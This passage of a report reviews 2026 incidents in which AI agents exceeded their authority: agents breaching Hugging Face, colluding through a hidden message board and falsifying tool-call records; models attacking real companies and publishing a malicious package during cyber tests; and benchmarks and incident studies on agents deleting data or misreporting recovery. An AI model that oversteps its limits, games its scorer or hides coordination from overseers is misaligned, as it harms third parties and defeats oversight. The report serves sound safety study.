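- **July 11:** Agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They obtained some of the company's own credentials, then ran commands on its servers.
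- **July 12:** Less than 13 hours after first running code there, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face cut off their access.

In total, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. One agent changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but the change never reached the company's products.

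Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying an autonomous agent system had driven the breach "end to end". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 in response to an alert. By then, agents running a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator access and then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research network. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which led the companies to realize they might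 be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. It has since redesigned the environment and tested whether its production safeguards would have caught the agents.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

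The clearest evidence concerns the impossible tasks. For 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Yet these tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

The number of impossible tasks may be even higher. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a model got the flag, so models may have "solved" some of these tasks another way.

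Agents were also more likely to join the message board if they could reason for longer. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI let some of them reason for much longer than its products allow. This gave an agent with an impossible task more time to probe its surroundings. An agent's list of tools would be the same whether it ran for an hour or for days.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for using tools they were never meant to have. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value, but the site had no function for doing this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original library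 and copied that instead. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the persistent model. The rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes they carried the habit over to settings without it.

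These findings fit what happened in July, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. The trends come from a review of past training, and OpenAI gives no comparison with a similar model that wasn't rewarded for such tricks. OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of circumstances. The scale was unusual, but agents had been leaving one another messages since May, in several training runs. OpenAI itself says that broken tasks and faulty tools are hard to avoid in training on that scale.

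### METR's investigation

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. METR published its findings on the same day as OpenAI.

The investigation was independent but had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information. METR did not examine the causes in training or check OpenAI's report, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the account of rewarded tools. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that it had been deceptive.

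METR confirms that many agents turned to the message board because their tasks were impossible. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 percent took part.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says that they were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, which let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended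 vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

To compare the motives, METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI also says, in its shorter account, that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents going, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. A reviewer could hardly have predicted the attack from the agents' assigned tasks, because it depended partly on a false belief about how OpenAI would grade the agents.

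The agents generally understood they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent refused to take part, and a few others limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it.

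The message board also gave the agents a new source of instructions. One agent took over a predecessor's notes and then sent hundreds of assignments to others. In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. A safety review that considered only OpenAI's prompts would have missed these instructions.

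Working together also let the agents do things no single agent could have done. An agent normally can't learn how its answer is scored, because it stops running once it submits. On the board, agents running out of time volunteered to leave behind programs that would report on the scorer afterward, even though this put their own tasks at risk. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their tool calls, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods.

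### How each assumption failed

In this case, the list of actions gained new items, described others too narrowly, and in one respect stayed the same while the agents found ways to do more with it:

| Step | What a reviewer might have assumed | How the list failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes on the server, May | Agents use the server only to get packages | Too narrow a description |
| Reaching the internet through the server, May and July | The server contacts the internet only to download packages | Too narrow a description, with a gap that took a capable model to find |
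| Becoming administrators, June 26 | Agents are ordinary users of the server | New actions |
| Writing messages in folder names, July 8 | Agents can't leave notes without the shared credential | Too narrow a description |
| Using other people's credentials, July 10 to 13 | Agents have only the credentials OpenAI gave them | New actions |
| Running commands at Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Agents run commands only in their own test environment | New actions |
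| Pooling their work, July 8 to 13 | Each agent works alone | More ability with the same actions |
| Using keys that earlier agents left behind, July 19 | One run can't give access to the next | New actions |

The software flaws don't fit neatly into one category. They existed before the agents started, so in a sense the list was already wrong, but in practice it was good enough for any model that could not find the flaws. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The same container could therefore be safe for one model and unsafe for its successor. Pooling had a similar effect, although no individual model had become more capable.

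A reviewer could have found the message board in advance, though not the flaws that nobody knew about. Every agent could both write to the package server and read from it, as with the shared mailbox in Bishop and Snyder's example. Bishop and Snyder's test would have found this from the access rules alone, without predicting what the agents would do. The route to the internet was harder to judge. Under the rules, agents could send requests to the server and the server could contact the internet, so a reviewer could have concluded at most that agents might be able to reach the internet. Ruling that out would have required confidence that the server's software had no exploitable flaws.

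## Cyber evaluations at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package server before they could use the internet freely. In two other sets of hacking tests in 2026, agents had internet access from the start. Anthropic had left it open by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed it on purpose. In both cases, agents targeted real people or companies without breaking out of a sandbox.

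### Four incidents at Anthropic

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests the model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, some run with an outside firm, Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems they could attack or where they could look for the flag.

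Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents:

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | Got into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
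| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Downloaded user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It expected someone in the exercise to install a certain package from PyPI | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
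| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic believes the 15 systems all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.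 A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so the company concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It blames the misconfiguration and two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it continues a task even when this could cause harm.

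### How Opus 4.7 took a reachable system to be an allowed one

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the website of the company it attacked was real and had real users. It still assumed that the site was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched.

This would have been a reasonable inference on the network Anthropic had described. If an exercise has no connection to the outside world, everything the agent can reach belongs to the exercise. Opus 4.7 and its testers both assumed that it could reach only the systems the testers intended. A live website with more than 400 real users was good evidence that this assumption was false, but the model almost never questioned it.

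Anthropic paused the transcript at several points during the attack and asked Opus 4.7 about its situation. The model said the company was real in 89 percent of its answers, and said it was authorized to access the system in 75 percent. On average, it put the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25 percent, which should have been enough to make it stop and check. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it did not cover such a system.

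Anthropic then ran resampling experiments. In these, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit the information in front of the model, and let it continue from there many times. If an edit changes how often the model attacks, that information probably matters to its decision. These were the results for Opus 4.7:

| Edit | Replays in which it acted on the real site | Replays in which it did more than read |
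|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the user that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Information about authorization made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none because the model already accepted that it was. Stating in the original prompt which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented this incident, although Anthropic did not test a rule given that early.

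### How Mythos 5 explained away the real internet

Mythos 5 correctly assumed at first that its exercise was a simulation, but it kept assuming this after reaching the real internet. When it noticed PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it reasoned that uploading malicious code to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

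To check whether the model could have recognized that a system was real, Anthropic showed each tool result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1 percent that way, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. Some of this gap must come from the method, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original model. But the method can't explain the 72 percent, because the model did classify those results, usually incorrectly.

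Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, more than 1,300 actions later, the figure was close to zero. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27 percent of answers, against 13 percent).

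In the resampling experiments, Anthropic made the internet look more obviously real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. This edit raised the share of replays in which the model's output described the target as possibly real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which the model acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent.

Only a blunt statement stopped the model from continuing the upload by its original route. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by that route. In 22 percent of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

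Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55 percent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40 percent after three turns. The whole run was almost 1,900 actions long. These replays began in the middle of an attack, which may have made the model more likely to continue, but they give little reason to think a scope rule at the top of the prompt would have kept the model in scope for hours.

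### Agents that had no way to give up

The other two models had lost their targets, so they could no longer complete their tasks as intended. The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, did test whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a full replica. It took 31 percent of the evidence to point to the real internet. A separate copy that was shown the same evidence piece by piece put the figure at 66 percent.

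This model later recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It did much better when Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment was broken. In replays that started when the model found its target down, it used the command within four turns every time.

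The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for aborting the task, but a misconfiguration in the harness kept the command from working. After the model's first attempt to give up failed, it went looking for other machines, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. The testers' list of actions was therefore wrong both in leaving out the internet and in including an abort command that did not work.

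Training may also have made Mythos 5 less willing to give up. Early versions of some training tasks were impossible, and they rewarded the model for accepting this. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and chose the one without, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

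### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI gave its agents the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

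| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

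The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. As on OpenAI's package server, an agent's available actions depended partly on what earlier agents had left behind.

AISI says that the agents were fundamentally trying to complete their task, and names several things that contributed:

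- The agents were persistent, and kept looking for routes that the testers had not intended.
- The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so this is only part of the explanation.
- AISI's monitoring was general security monitoring, which picked up the traffic afterward. Nothing watched the test itself as it ran.
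- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

The institute also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Unlike Anthropic, AISI counted the internet among the things its agents could use, but it wrongly expected them to use it only for downloads. That assumption had apparently been close enough to true for weaker models.

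Willison (2026) thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI did keep the agents away from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work.

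### How often newer models do the same

Both organizations built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. Anthropic gave its models capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It measured the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. At AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

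| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but the tests gave very different results for its successors. Anthropic counted more kinds of behavior, and its test used an automated auditor that tried to provoke the model. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and that it doesn't know how often the test's conditions arise in real use. Neither column is an estimate of how often these models would attack someone in practice.

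Another problem is that the models were right when they called these environments simulated. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks a website it correctly recognizes as fake is less worrying than one that attacks a real website, but the models in the incidents could not reliably tell the two apart.

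Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. The newer Anthropic models suspected they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are similarly hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

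GPT-5.5's zero may also be weak evidence of restraint. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's result is therefore closer to an inability argument, and could change with an easier target or a better harness.

### What the models believed

AISI said in August that it could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Its later investigation found that Mythos 5's answers did not predict its actions well. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as a harness would. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then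 either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue with simulated tools.

With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope, yet it still attacked in every replay with all 16. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the other six models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

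This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one clear line stopped the upload every time. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to continue. The reminders about scope had also lost much of their effect within three turns. But the two attacks were different, and nobody has tested both kinds of edit on the same attack.

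Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was inclined to finish its task. Part of their evidence is that all 15 types of clearly invalid argument they listed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

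A habit from training could produce the same pattern. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. A model with this habit would mistake real systems for simulations more often than the reverse, even if it had no motive to justify its actions. The habit less easily explains why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm when it chose its plan and then stopped acknowledging it, although the model's repeated references to a simulation could have reinforced the habit.

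Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the model's internal activity. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR had apparently published neither review by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, not on an investigation of the incidents. The detailed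 accounts of what these models were thinking therefore come from Anthropic, which trained most of them, and AISI, whose test went wrong.

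## How often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work

The agents' task in the cyber tests was to break into computers. Most agents do ordinary work, such as sorting email or fixing software, with no attacker involved. They still sometimes do things their users never asked for or had explicitly ruled out.

### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." In the post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the harness condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent it four messages in about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but had to run to her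 computer to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had deleted more than 200 emails by then. Yue called her own part a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

OpenClaw could delete emails the whole time. The only restraint was an instruction in the prompt to wait, which was lost when the context was condensed.

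In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not reach a live one.

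Incidents like these make the news because something went badly wrong. They can't show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody counts the times an agent does a task such as sorting an inbox correctly.

### How AuthorizationBench works

Zhang and colleagues built a test called AuthorizationBench to measure overstepping directly. Each task has its own authorization contract, which lists completion criteria and unauthorized actions. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one of the criteria, and as overstepping if it includes at least one of the unauthorized actions.

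The researchers started with 44 real cases of overstepping from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each one into a task with simulated services, such as an email account or a shop. They then made 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time: its setting, the stakes, or the pressure on the agent to overstep. In 118 of the resulting 286 tasks, the pressure came from malicious text planted by a third party. The other 168 used ordinary pressures, including:

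- an instruction that doesn't make clear where to stop
- an old instruction that no longer applies
- so much material that the agent loses an early detail about its limits, as happened to Yue
- an authorized route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut
- a person with no say in the matter who argues that the forbidden action is reasonable

Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the results. A human checked 100 runs and agreed with that model in 97 of them about whether the agent had overstepped.

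### What the runs showed

| Runs compared | Share that overstepped |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest and highest of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Malicious text and ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Overstepping does direct harm and does none (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

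GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the lowest rate and GLM 5.3 at high effort the highest, both in OpenAI's harness.

Agents completed 92 percent of the tasks but overstepped in 19.1 percent of the completed runs. A test that checked only completion would have passed more than 1,200 runs in which the agent did something unauthorized. Agents also overstepped in runs they did not finish. For example, when a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

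More reasoning made no difference on average, but the rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers can't assume that letting a model think longer will keep it within the user's request.

Ordinary pressure caused more overstepping than malicious text did, across all four models and all three harnesses. This may be because developers train models to recognize planted commands, whereas a vague request or a tempting shortcut doesn't look like an attack. Defenses that only filter out planted commands would not help with these cases. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping was small enough to be due to chance.

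Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, which gave 720 combinations of agent and task. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of these. If each run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47 percent. The same agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, which makes the problem easier to find by testing than random lapses would be.

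According to the paper, a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. This applies only to tasks like the ones tested, which all derive from cases where an agent had already overstepped and include some pressure to do it again. The rate in everyday use is probably lower. However, the judge looked only for the actions listed in *O* and would have missed any other unauthorized actions. The runs were also limited to 35 turns, so we can't tell from them what happens over days of work.

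### Consulting the user

Agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 8.3 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The odds of overstepping were about 40 percent lower in runs where the agent consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and type of task.

This is an association, and consulting the user may not have prevented the overstepping. An agent that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both contacted the user and overstepped, it made contact only after it had first overstepped.

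The user in these tests was a language model that always replied and had instructions to refuse every action in *O*. Real people are less reliable. Participants in Yan's study approved much of an assistant's overreach. Zhang and colleagues say researchers need to study real users before concluding that asking the user reduces overstepping.

### Why the sandbox left the forbidden path open

For every task built from a real case, Zhang and colleagues checked that an agent could both follow the authorized route and take the forbidden action. The sandbox deliberately blocked neither, so the 19.2 percent is the rate at which agents overstep when only the model's own restraint can prevent it.

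Access rules would stop some of these actions in deployment. Emily's agent could not have deleted anything with a read-only mail tool. Other cases are harder to cover. In one task, the user wants an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The agent is authorized to send the dates but not the full export they come from, which includes unreleased recordings and guest lists. A rule that permits messages to the booking agent allows both. A developer has to work out which unauthorized actions the rules would block and rely on the model's restraint for the rest.

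Real work may also be harder than AuthorizationBench because every task in the benchmark had an authorized way to finish. In the cyber incidents, agents often went out of bounds after their tasks became impossible.

### Stated limits and tempting shortcuts

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that helps explain when agents overstep. It gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks, with about 7,500 runs in total. In one task, the user asks for a general tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are trash, and another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

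Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped with the paragraph and overstepped 17.1 percent of the time without it. Stating the limits clearly seems to work well in short tasks, but it is less dependable in long ones, where the harness may drop the instruction, as in Yue's case, or the model may stop following it, as Mythos 5 often did within three turns of a reminder.

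The harness also made a large difference. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, depending on the model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three products. AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands but found almost no difference between harnesses, possibly because its OpenHands agents consulted the user about as often as agents in the other two harnesses.

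*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks with no attacker. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail, even though the contact record it already has is enough. Models that completed more than 90 percent of the tasks exceeded their authorization in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday behavior. They generally kept a task only if an agent took an unauthorized shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs.

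Agents mostly overstepped by reading too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the data it was authorized to use in 54 percent of tasks, compared with 16 to 20 percent for each of the other three types. Permission systems tend to put few limits on reading. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets read-only tools run without review.

More capable models overstepped more in this benchmark, whereas AuthorizationBench found no relationship between completing tasks and overstepping. The range of models tested probably explains much of the difference. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 percent of Cao and colleagues' runs, but it completed the task in only 27 percent, which suggests that its low rate reflects inability more than restraint. AuthorizationBench tested only fairly strong models, so it could not have detected this pattern.

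### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures that users had noticed themselves. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, including:

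| What the agent did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

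These figures are shares of complaints, not of all the tasks agents performed. People are more likely to post about an agent that frustrated them than one that did its job. Most of the communities focus on coding or running models at home, and one of them, r/ClaudeAI, supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 posts. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample.

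Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, giving each one short scenarios that illustrated five of the 23 failure types. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. Five of the 17 participants asked about bypassed security controls had experienced this failure, though it made up only 1.3 percent of the Reddit failures.

Participants also expected the most serious failures, such as bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Counts that rely on users' reports may therefore be especially low for these failures.

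Users can also object when an agent oversteps its instructions and the result is good. *Assistant or Actor?*, a study with 20 participants, describes "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that an agent did something competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. Fifteen participants wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do.

### Access granted for one purpose and used for another

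Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping types. The most common, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user thought they had asked for. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

Another type, "overextension of delegated authority", covers 44 incidents in which access or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend to other activities. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. That access suited the engineer's job but was far broader than fixing one bug required. Kiro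 decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

At a company called PocketOS, a coding agent doing a routine task used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete the live database, and it deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds. A reviewer who listed the token as "manages domains" would have understated the agent's access even before the agent started the task.

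Access can also last longer than intended. Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

We can't tell from the counts how common any of these failures are, because the databases contain only incidents that somebody made public. The 695 incidents cover chatbots as well as agents, and in 453 of them a person was involved at every step. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed more than 200 altogether.

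### The survey in which 65 percent of firms reported a problem

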